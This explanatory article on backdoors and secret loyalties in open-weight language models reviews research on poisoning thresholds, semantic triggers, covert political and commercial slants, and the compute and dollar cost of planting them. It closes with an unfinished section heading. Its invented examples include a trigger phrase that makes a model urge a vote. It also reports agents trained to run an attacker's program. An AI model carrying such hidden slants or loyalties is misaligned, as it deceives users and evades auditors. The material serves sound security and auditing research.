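# Hidden backdoors and biases in open-weight language models, and what they mean for auditing neutrality

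## What is a hidden bias in a language model, and what would it mean for a model to be neutral?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment should come next. A hidden bias is a slant that appears only under certain conditions, so someone trying out the model may not notice it. The slant can favour a party, a government, a company or a single politician, and it can get into the model by accident or because somebody trained it in. Computer scientists call the deliberate kind a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has put into a model to appear only under a chosen condition. Backdoors are a particular worry with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, usually without access to the training data. They also complicate any promise that a model is politically neutral, because a model with a backdoor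 can give balanced answers in every test that doesn't include the condition.

### How a model comes by its behaviour

A model's behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), which are numbers set by training rather than by hand. Most current models have billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 13 billion weights on up to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than any team of people could read and check.

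Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a small dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text-predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model again for their own purposes. The LoRA method does this with little compute by training a small add-on to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

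A company that downloads an open-weight model gets its numerical weights but no explanation of them. In ordinary software, a reviewer can look for the harmful line of code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that a behaviour learned from poisoned data leaves no such line for a security tool to flag.

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

A model holds no single stored answer to a question. It assigns a probability to each possible answer and draws one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows one set of probabilities when the trigger is in the input and another set when it is not:

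p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if the trigger T is in x

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), otherwise

Here x is the input and y is the answer. The baseline distribution describes how an ordinary assistant behaves. The target distribution produces the payload, which is whatever the person who planted the backdoor wanted.

Every model's output depends on its input. For example, a question in French usually gets an answer in French. A backdoor differs because somebody chose the condition that triggers it and trained the model on poisoned examples, which are texts that teach the hidden behaviour. The people who rely on the model also do not know about it.

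### From open bias to secret loyalty

In a hypothetical town, the Harbour Party and the Orchard Party are competing in an election, and many residents ask the same model questions. The model could favour the Orchard Party in at least four ways.

| Case | When the slant appears | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Open bias | In any conversation about the parties | The model describes the Orchard Party more warmly, whoever asks and however they put it. |
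| Fixed-trigger backdoor | When an exact string is in the input | The model is even-handed until a request contains the words "blue kettle 41". Then it urges a vote for the Orchard Party. |
| Bias tied to a topic | When the request concerns a chosen subject, in any wording | The model is even-handed on schools and taxes. On the sale of the port, it presents the Orchard plan as common sense and the Harbour plan as reckless. |
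| Secret loyalty | Whenever an answer could help the principal | The model leaves a scandal about the Orchard leader out of a journalist's briefing, recommends her brother's firm to the council and gives Harbour campaigners weaker advice. |

Banerjee and Aarne rank the cases in roughly this order, from least to most worrying. They consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying because it shows up consistently, so evaluators can find it by prompting the model repeatedly on politically sensitive subjects. Those tests can miss a bias activated by a fixed trigger, but someone has to get the trigger string in front of the model. A semantic trigger is a topic, so users can activate it themselves just by asking about that topic, as residents do when they ask about the port.

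At the far end of the table, the planter no longer has to specify the condition or the payload. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes these loyalties by their activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth ranges from a single password to continuous assessment of every conversation for chances to help the principal, the person or organisation whose interests the model serves. Action breadth ranges from one fixed output to whatever the model selects as most useful in the situation. By definition, the loyalty must also be undisclosed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* notes that a secret loyalty escapes the market pressure and public criticism that a developer would face for writing the loyalty into its published rules for the model.

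Researchers disagree about what counts as secret loyalty. *Secretly Loyal AIs* reserves the term for sophisticated conduct, such as scheming on the principal's behalf or responding to subtle cues in the surroundings, and excludes a model that merely drops its refusals when it reads a password. Banerjee and Aarne hold a similar view and judge that current models lack the awareness and agency for secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) study a more modest version, which they call narrow secret loyalty. Their models encourage a user to take extreme action on behalf of one particular politician, but only if the user already holds extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. A broader definition, which counts any hidden disposition to advance a principal's interests, is more practical for auditors because it includes the narrow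 kind, which researchers can already build and test.

### Three measures of a hidden behaviour

Souly and colleagues use three measures, which one of their experiments illustrates. They trained a model to switch from English to German whenever a trigger appeared.

- The activation rate (their term is attack success rate) is the share of answers with the trigger present in which the model switches to German.
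- Clean accuracy is the share of answers without the trigger in which the model does not switch.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of answers to a similar-looking but different trigger in which the model does not switch.

A planter wants all three at 100%. Ordinary evaluations consist almost entirely of requests without the trigger, so they measure clean accuracy, and on that measure a model with a well-made backdoor looks the same as a model without one. Suppose the sale of the port comes up in one request in 10,000 and the activation rate is 70%. An evaluator who gives the model 1,000 randomly chosen requests then has about a 7% chance of seeing the payload at least once. If the trigger is an arbitrary string that nobody types by accident, the chance is practically zero.

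Near-trigger accuracy measures precision. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) used a similar measure on classifiers, programs that sort inputs under labels. It counted how often an attack succeeded "with a wrong key", which ideally would be 0% of the time. Real backdoors can be much less precise. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models only fragments of the trigger, a single token set off the smallest model about half the time, while another family of models responded much less to partial triggers. The two-line definition above is therefore an idealisation. This imprecision helps auditors, who may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor.

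Lamerton and Roger separately measure how a model with a secret loyalty behaves in two kinds of near miss. Activation selectivity is the share of cases in which the model behaves normally when the politician is the one it is loyal to but the activating condition is absent. Principal selectivity is the share in which it behaves normally when the condition is present but the politician is someone else. If principal selectivity is low, the model may have learned a general sympathy for politicians of a certain type.

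### Who could plant one

The original developer has the most power because it chooses the pretraining text, does the fine-tuning and decides what to publish about both. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) argues that the developer may be the adversary when the aim is to sway opinion, whereas most research on backdoors treats the developer as the victim. A malicious developer doesn't need to keep the poisoned examples rare and could fine-tune the model entirely on them. An insider acting without the company's knowledge can have the same access. Banerjee and Aarne worry about engineers, who work directly on data and weights, and about executives, who can often override security rules.

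Someone who republishes an altered copy starts from weights that another organisation trained. They cannot influence the pretraining, but they fully control any later fine-tuning and can upload the result to a public site such as Hugging Face. Das and colleagues observe that users there can see little of a model's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. A bolder attacker could replace the genuine file with a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest guarding against this with checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it.

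The third possible planter only adds texts to the training data, for instance by posting them on web pages that developers are likely to collect. Souly and colleagues assume that this attacker can write a fixed number of training texts and controls nothing else about the training. In their experiments, about 250 documents were enough for a crude backdoor. But the attacker cannot be sure that the texts will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". Fine-tuning data offers a more limited opportunity, through the outside contractors who write or label it. As Bullwinkel and colleagues note, a developer may also include poisoned text unknowingly, so a backdoor in a model does not by itself show that the organisation that released the model planted it.

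The evidence needed to clear a model depends on who might have introduced the bias. A match between a downloaded copy and the developer's original rules out tampering by a republisher, but it provides no evidence about whether the developer introduced a bias.

### Neutrality as equal treatment of paired requests

"Neutral" is too vague to test until someone specifies a comparison. The usual one takes a request, changes only the party, person, company or group that it names, and checks whether the two answers are equivalent. Write x_A and x_B for the two versions and s for a score of the answer, such as its warmth, its helpfulness or whether it is a refusal. A model is neutral over a set of requests R, within a tolerance ε, if

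| average s(x_A) − average s(x_B) | ≤ ε, for every request x in R.

The averages matter because a model can answer the same request differently each time. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar idea, uniform neutrality, as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L). This means that the model M responds to a request x in about the same way under two sets of circumstances, K and L. In one of the paper's examples, a question about where to register to vote should get an equally informative answer in a liberal state and in a conservative one.

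Recent tests follow the same design. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, has the model argue both for and against each, and scores consistency of tone and of substantive help separately. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in scenarios of international conflict and compares the resulting differences with those in control pairs. In that test, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-397B refused by rejecting the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs respectively, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. GPT-OSS-120B often refused both versions, which is unhelpful but even-handed.

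That last result points to a weakness of the definition, since a model that refuses everything passes. Another weakness is that equivalent answers need not be identical. If one of two politicians has a criminal conviction, an accurate model will mention it for that politician alone, and somebody has to decide whether the difference counts as bias. For hidden biases, the main difficulty is that the claim covers only the requests in the set R. The slant towards the Orchard Party will probably show if both requests in a pair contain "blue kettle 41", but if R doesn't include that phrase, the backdoored model scores as well as a clean one.

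Other researchers define neutrality differently. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) counts an answer as neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping their approval balanced, and tests this definition with 7,434 participants. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) applies a separate standard to each type of prompt, because a factual question and a request to argue one side call for different kinds of balance. These definitions may give different results from the paired test. For example, two answers could treat the parties alike and still annoy one party's voters more.

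### Is neutrality attainable?

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible, in theory and in practice. Their theoretical argument is that every response to a political question takes some position, including a moderate answer, and that silence tends to favour the stronger side. They add that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility, and that nobody could verify neutrality because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to discern. In practice, they argue, the training texts and the people who rate a model's answers have their own biases, and a model that is balanced on average may still lean in a given reply. Borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz, they conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree, and they offer eight ways to approximate it. One is uniform neutrality, with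 the caveat that a model can be perfectly consistent and still biased in each answer.

Fisher and colleagues' argument is persuasive against promises of a model with no political effect, but less so against more limited promises. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and dismissed only the last as plainly impossible. Fisher and colleagues also allow that some specific forms of neutrality may be achievable for people who accept the underlying values.

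A promise that a model has no concealed, deliberate bias is a limited one. It resembles what Banerjee and Aarne call integrity, the absence of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. They regard the meaning of "neutral" as contested, with different groups holding incompatible views of balance. But whether somebody secretly trained a model to favour the Orchard Party is a question with an answer, and supporters of both parties could accept the same evidence for it. Auditors also have something specific to look for. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* frames the question as whether a model gives one entity special weight in its actions, compared with controls. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have a starting point because such a loyalty targets a specific principal.

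The reply does not settle the point about intentions. A payload triggered by an arbitrary string is hard to explain as an accident, so the behaviour itself is good evidence of design. A slant on one topic is much more ambiguous, because lopsided web text could produce it without anyone intending it, and an auditor would need training records or some other trace to tell whether it was deliberate. The word "unauthorised" doesn't help when the developer planted the bias, because the developer can authorise anything, so the complaint has to rest on concealment. A model can also pass this narrower test while openly favouring one party in every answer, so a buyer who wants even-handed treatment still needs the paired requests.

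## How much data and computing does it take to plant one?

A crude backdoor takes between a few dozen and about a thousand poisoned examples. Someone who has the model's weights can train it in minutes on a single GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training. Subtler behaviour takes more data and computing. The narrow secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built took about 60,000 training conversations, which works out at a few hours on one GPU. An outsider who slips texts into a developer's training data needs no computing power, because the developer runs the training, but has much less control over the result.

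### The 250-document result

Researchers used to measure the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, such as 0.1% in earlier pretraining experiments. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that view in October 2025 by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500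 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every combination three times.

The payload was gibberish, so the team scored each model's output with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents, and the team tested no number in between, so the threshold for this payload is somewhere from 100 to 250.

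The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked about as well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, once each had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

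For the backdoor that switches from English to German, the team took a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, and continued its training on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The activation rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But when the team packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them. The team suspects that the number of times the weights are adjusted on poisoned examples matters, as well as the number of examples.

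Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger accompanied them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the activation rate. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's online service. There the German backdoor's activation rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 9% in the smallest dataset to 0.05% in the largest.

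To summarise the Llama runs, the team searched for a formula and arrived at

activation rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−k), with k = 0.86^β

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example shrinks k by 14%, which moves the activation rate closer to its ceiling of 86%. Solving for a rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. By this formula, then, a dataset 100 times larger calls for only four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so it describes the range they tested and is a poor guide outside it.

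### Why the count matters more than the share

Each poisoned document moves the weights a little towards linking the trigger with the payload. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken that link, even if a million more are added. They do have some effect, since the German backdoor slowly faded when the team continued training on clean text alone. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset any dilution. Their results fit this account, but they didn't test the mechanism directly.

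Other fine-tuning experiments mostly agree about the count. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at around 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors in agents (models that operate software tools) and reports that no run installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence for a trend, because it covers only two sizes and the larger model had just one to four runs at each count, but it is consistent with the pretraining results.

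The threshold still depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues varied a single training setting on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples that all came at the beginning of fine-tuning mostly failed, because training on the clean examples after them gradually removed the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, runs near the threshold succeeded or failed depending on the random starting point. An outsider controls none of these things, so they would be wise to plant more than the minimum.

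Needing only a fixed number of poisoned documents makes a backdoor harder to prevent by filtering training data. If an attacker has planted 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 99% of them still leaves 250 behind. The attacker also gets more places to plant them as training sets grow.

### When clean data helps the attacker

The share of poisoned data can make a difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new copy trained on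 the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never did so on the control prompts.

Training longer on the poisoned lists did not produce the effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data gave a rate of at most 4.0%. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all the lists were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all were poisoned.

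Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, so the behaviour doesn't carry over to ordinary conversation. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger links German to the trigger instead. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data in task and format, and unrelated instructions alone did not produce the effect.

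Planting the backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a parallel experiment, the poisoned examples gave obsolete names for American birds, which led models to write as if they lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, a small Google model, Gemma-3-4b-it, wrote this way in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, the figure was 7.7%. Clarke and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with the main lesson of the 250-document study, that dilution is no defence. They also mean that a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a small model on that batch alone may see no effect, even though the same batch would plant a backdoor in the full mixture.

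### A harder payload in pretraining

Gibberish is about the easiest payload to teach and has little use beyond vandalism. Souly and colleagues said they had not established whether more complex behaviour needs more data, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to smuggle out data.

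In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. One version of the backdoor used a rare string as its trigger. Another used ordinary file paths containing a certain company's name, so the victim's own work could set it off.

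At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, and the rare string worked on 10.5%. These measures are generous, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. They then lowered the poisoning rate for the rare string, with a single training run at each level. The trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts at a rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise.

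So ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for reliable gibberish produced a backdoor that rarely worked. By simple proportion, the 20.0% result took around 500,000 documents. Part of the difference may come from the harder payload and part from the clean training that followed, but the experiment doesn't separate them. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, it also can't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data. With the file-path trigger, one style of poisoned document gave 92.7% and another gave 3.2% at the same poisoning rate, so a planter who chooses the wrong style may fail with any number of documents they could realistically plant.

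The results support the idea that larger models are easier to poison. With the file-path trigger and the better documents, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

### From a set phrase to a loyalty

The best comparison between a simple behaviour and a complicated one comes from Lamerton and Roger, who trained both into the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same method. The simple backdoor made the model output a fixed phrase declaring love for a politician whenever a particular sentence appeared. Almost all of the learning happened between 640 and 832 training samples, and by 896 the activation rate was 100%.

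The backdoor was not yet well hidden at that point. At around 1,024 samples, the model also produced the phrase on 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger, and this misfire rate fell to 1% only at about 16,000 samples. Limiting the phrase to inputs with the trigger took about 18 times as much data as getting it to appear.

The secret loyalty took 60,237 conversations to train and reached an activation rate of 69.5%. The model had to judge whether a user's extreme views would help the chosen politician, then respond to whatever that user had said. Many of the conversations showed it refusing users who lacked extreme views or who favoured somebody else. A version trained without these refusals activated slightly more often, at 77.0%, but its principal selectivity dropped from 100% to 81.0%, so it was much more likely to help the wrong politician. Part of the training data was therefore needed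 to make the loyalty more precise. *SilentCall* reports a similar use of benign data in agents. Among the models with at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 that acquired the backdoor misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts.

Lamerton and Roger write that the loyalty requires the full dataset of 60,000 samples. But their published activation rates come from finished models, so a smaller set might be enough. It is safer to conclude that a loyalty of this kind needs at most about 67 times as many samples as a set phrase.

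For this behaviour too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data, at least over a fourfold dilution. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on about 48,000 poisoned examples each, which made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. The activation rates were 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, and chance could explain the differences.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Data and result | Source |
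|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to a harmful request with "Sure" | Llama, 1B and 8B | About 50 poisoned examples | *The 'Sure' Trap* |
| Switching to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 poisoned examples for over 80% activation | Souly and colleagues |
| Gibberish, from pretraining | 600M to 13B | 250 documents enough, 100 too few | Souly and colleagues |
| Set phrase about a politician | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 896 samples for 100% activation | Lamerton and Roger |
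| Hidden use of a software tool | Open-weight agents | None below 750 poisoned examples, common from about 1,000 | *SilentCall* |
| Running an attacker's program, from pretraining | Qwen3, 4B | 2,500 documents for 1.4% success in 32 attempts | Hu and colleagues |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 32B | 60,237 conversations, refusals included, for about 70% activation | Lamerton and Roger |

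Payload complexity explains only some of the variation in these figures. A set phrase is no harder to learn than a switch into German, yet it took roughly ten times as many samples, probably because the teams trained in different ways and counted different things. Lamerton and Roger, for instance, counted all the training samples the model had seen, while others counted only the poisoned ones. A simple payload can also fail to produce the behavior the planter wants. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, the Llama models nearly always said "Sure" when the trigger was present but went on to give harmful content only 60–80% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo said "Sure" and stopped.

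### The computing bill

A standard rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Reading a token takes a model about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each weight takes about four more.

Lamerton and Roger do not give text lengths or GPU hours, so an estimate needs some assumptions. Suppose that a sample for the set phrase is 500 tokens long and a conversation for the loyalty is 1,500. Suppose also that a GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The simple backdoor then needs 900 × 500 = 450,000 tokens of training, and

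6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4.5 × 10^5) ≈ 1.9 × 10^16 operations,

or about 47 seconds. For the loyalty, the model went through the 60,237 conversations a little more than once, which makes about 122 million tokens and

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.22 × 10^8) ≈ 5.1 × 10^18 operations,

or about three and a half hours. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here.

| Job | Tokens | Operations | GPU time (arithmetic, not measured) |
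|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrase, 7B, to full activation | 450,000 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 47 seconds |
| Set phrase, 7B, until misfires fall to 1% | 8 million | 3.4 × 10^17 | 14 minutes |
| Secret loyalty, 1.5B | 122 million | 1.1 × 10^18 | 46 minutes |
| Secret loyalty, 7B | 122 million | 5.1 × 10^18 | 3.6 hours |
| Secret loyalty, 32B | 122 million | 2.3 × 10^19 | 16 hours |
| Pretraining a 13B model | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | 14,000 hours |

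These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Conversations twice as long would take twice the time, and short jobs rarely use a GPU's full capacity. LoRA, however, reduces the work by roughly a third because it leaves the original weights frozen. None of these errors would change the overall comparison with pretraining, which needs about 4,000 times as many operations as planting the loyalty in the 7-billion-parameter model and about a million times as many as planting the set phrase.

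At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, training the 7-billion-parameter loyalty costs about $11, and training the 32-billion-parameter version costs about $50. Pretraining the 13-billion-parameter model costs about $42,000. Preparing the data may cost more than training on it. Lamerton and Roger had other language models write their conversations, and 60,000 conversations of 1,500 tokens come to about 90 million tokens, or $90 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Failed attempts, testing and an expert's time would add to the cost. A small campaign group could still afford the total, and a regulator who watches only for very large training runs would not notice the training.

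When an attacker poisons pretraining data, the victim supplies the computing power to train on it. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 420,000 poisoned tokens added about 80 seconds of GPU time to a training run of 14,000 GPU-hours.

### Published price points

Reports from security practitioners also suggest that poisoning a model takes little data or money. The lowest count is ten malicious training examples, which Katie Paxton-Fear used in a July 2026 experiment to make an open-weight model run remote code, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026). The same report puts the cost of such poisoning at under $100. It is a machine-written summary of other coverage, so its figures are weaker evidence than a published experiment. Ten examples would be fewer than in most of the academic work, but not implausibly few, since Souly and colleagues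 passed 80% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as 20. An attacker can also train the model on the same ten examples many times.

The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a backdoored model that took 30 minutes to train on an A6000, a workstation GPU. Goldberg's trigger in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* was an everyday request for a summary of the day's meetings. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher used LoRA to put a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs. The semantic trigger was a request to change code in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and every response to such a request contained the payload. A topic can evidently work as a trigger with far fewer than 60,000 examples if the payload is simple.

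Goldberg and AISLE published on company websites, and startling demonstrations are good publicity, so their figures deserve some caution. The academic work involves commercial interests too. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so competes with open-weight ones, had staff on the teams of Souly, Hu and Clarke. But pretraining poisoning also endangers closed models, and several papers report similar counts, so any one company's interests are unlikely to explain them.

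For an outside attacker, the main expense is getting text into the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Souly and colleagues cite a separate estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that a developer's filters would remove the poisoned data.

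### The largest open-weight models

The largest model in the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters, and the largest with a narrow secret loyalty had 32 billion. The biggest open-weight models are far larger, and many use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights process each token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Souly and colleagues tested no models that large and no mixture-of-experts models.

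If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about 0.000003% of a hypothetical training set of 15 trillion tokens. Hu and colleagues expect very large models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they trained, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. However, their trend covers only a sevenfold range of sizes. They also note that developers now often add a stage between pretraining and assistant training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how that stage affects a backdoor.

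The number of operations needed to fine-tune a model depends on how many weights it uses for each token. If a mixture-of-experts model had 1 trillion parameters but used only 30 billion at a time, training the loyalty into it would take about as many operations as training it into the 32-billion-parameter model. Memory would be the greater obstacle. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and training also needs working space. Renting 32 such GPUs for a day at $3 an hour each would cost about $2,300. Someone able to edit the weights directly might avoid that expense.

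The estimate assumes that a very large model would need the same 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger got almost identical activation rates from that dataset in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, so a twentyfold increase in size did not raise the requirement. They used the full dataset each time and did not test whether the larger models would need less data.

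## Can the hidden behaviour be a political or commercial slant?

Yes, researchers have trained language models to disparage a chosen politician, company or cause while answering other questions much as before. Training a model to be more favourable to a subject has worked less well, largely because the models' answers on most subjects were already polite. A slant can also appear unintentionally, since fine-tuning on harmless-looking text sometimes changes a model's answers on subjects the text never mentions.

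### An instruction that nobody types

Anyone can slant a chatbot openly by adding an instruction to a request, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained models to behave as if the instruction were there whenever the topic came up. They call the missing instruction a virtual prompt. The topic is the backdoor's semantic trigger, and the slanted answer is its payload. A developer could get the same effect by secretly adding the instruction to every request, but users can sometimes get a model to reveal such text, whereas a model trained this way has no added text to reveal.

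The poisoned examples are ordinary questions about the topic, paired with slanted answers. None of them includes the instruction, so the model learns it from what the answers have in common. Requests about Biden and Kamala Harris produce somewhat different activity inside the model, which probably allows training to attach the negative tone to Biden alone. The rest of the training data has normal answers on other subjects, so nothing pushes the model to change those.

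Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of the examples with poisoned ones, trained a separate model for each topic and direction, and had ChatGPT judge the tone of the answers to 200 new questions per topic.

| Topic | Negative answers, before and after training for a negative slant | Positive answers, before and after training for a positive slant |
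|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% → 32.0% | 35.5% → 73.0% |

The hidden negative slants were about as strong as open ones. A more capable OpenAI model that was openly told to be negative gave negative answers on the three topics 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0% of the time. Far fewer poisoned examples also worked. With 52 examples, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples the figure was 26%. Using more than 520 examples made little difference, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, can't be answered with a slant.

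Answers on other topics barely changed. In the model slanted against Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5% and about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36.0%. The largest spillover was from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind, where negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%.

Testing neutrality by comparing two names can mislead, as the Trump figures show. The clean model was more negative about Trump than about Biden by 35.5 percentage points. Poisoning the model against Biden cut the gap to 8.5 points, so a test that compared only these two politicians would have made the poisoned model look more neutral. Comparing Biden with Harris would have revealed the slant. The questions about each politician were similar in type but not matched word for word, so the gaps are approximate.

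Users would struggle to notice the slant. The quality of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of ten, but when Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without looking things up. Asking the 7-billion-parameter model to avoid bias had almost no effect. The same request cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12% in a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, still well above the 0.5% from a clean model.

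Adding fair examples about the topic to the training data weakens the slant, although unrelated clean data failed to dilute other backdoors. With about 260 poisoned examples in the training set, adding about 520 fair ones about Biden reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 13.0%. A developer could do this for a few sensitive subjects but, as Yan and colleagues point out, nobody can cover every controversial topic in advance.

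### Stronger slants and ordinary exam results

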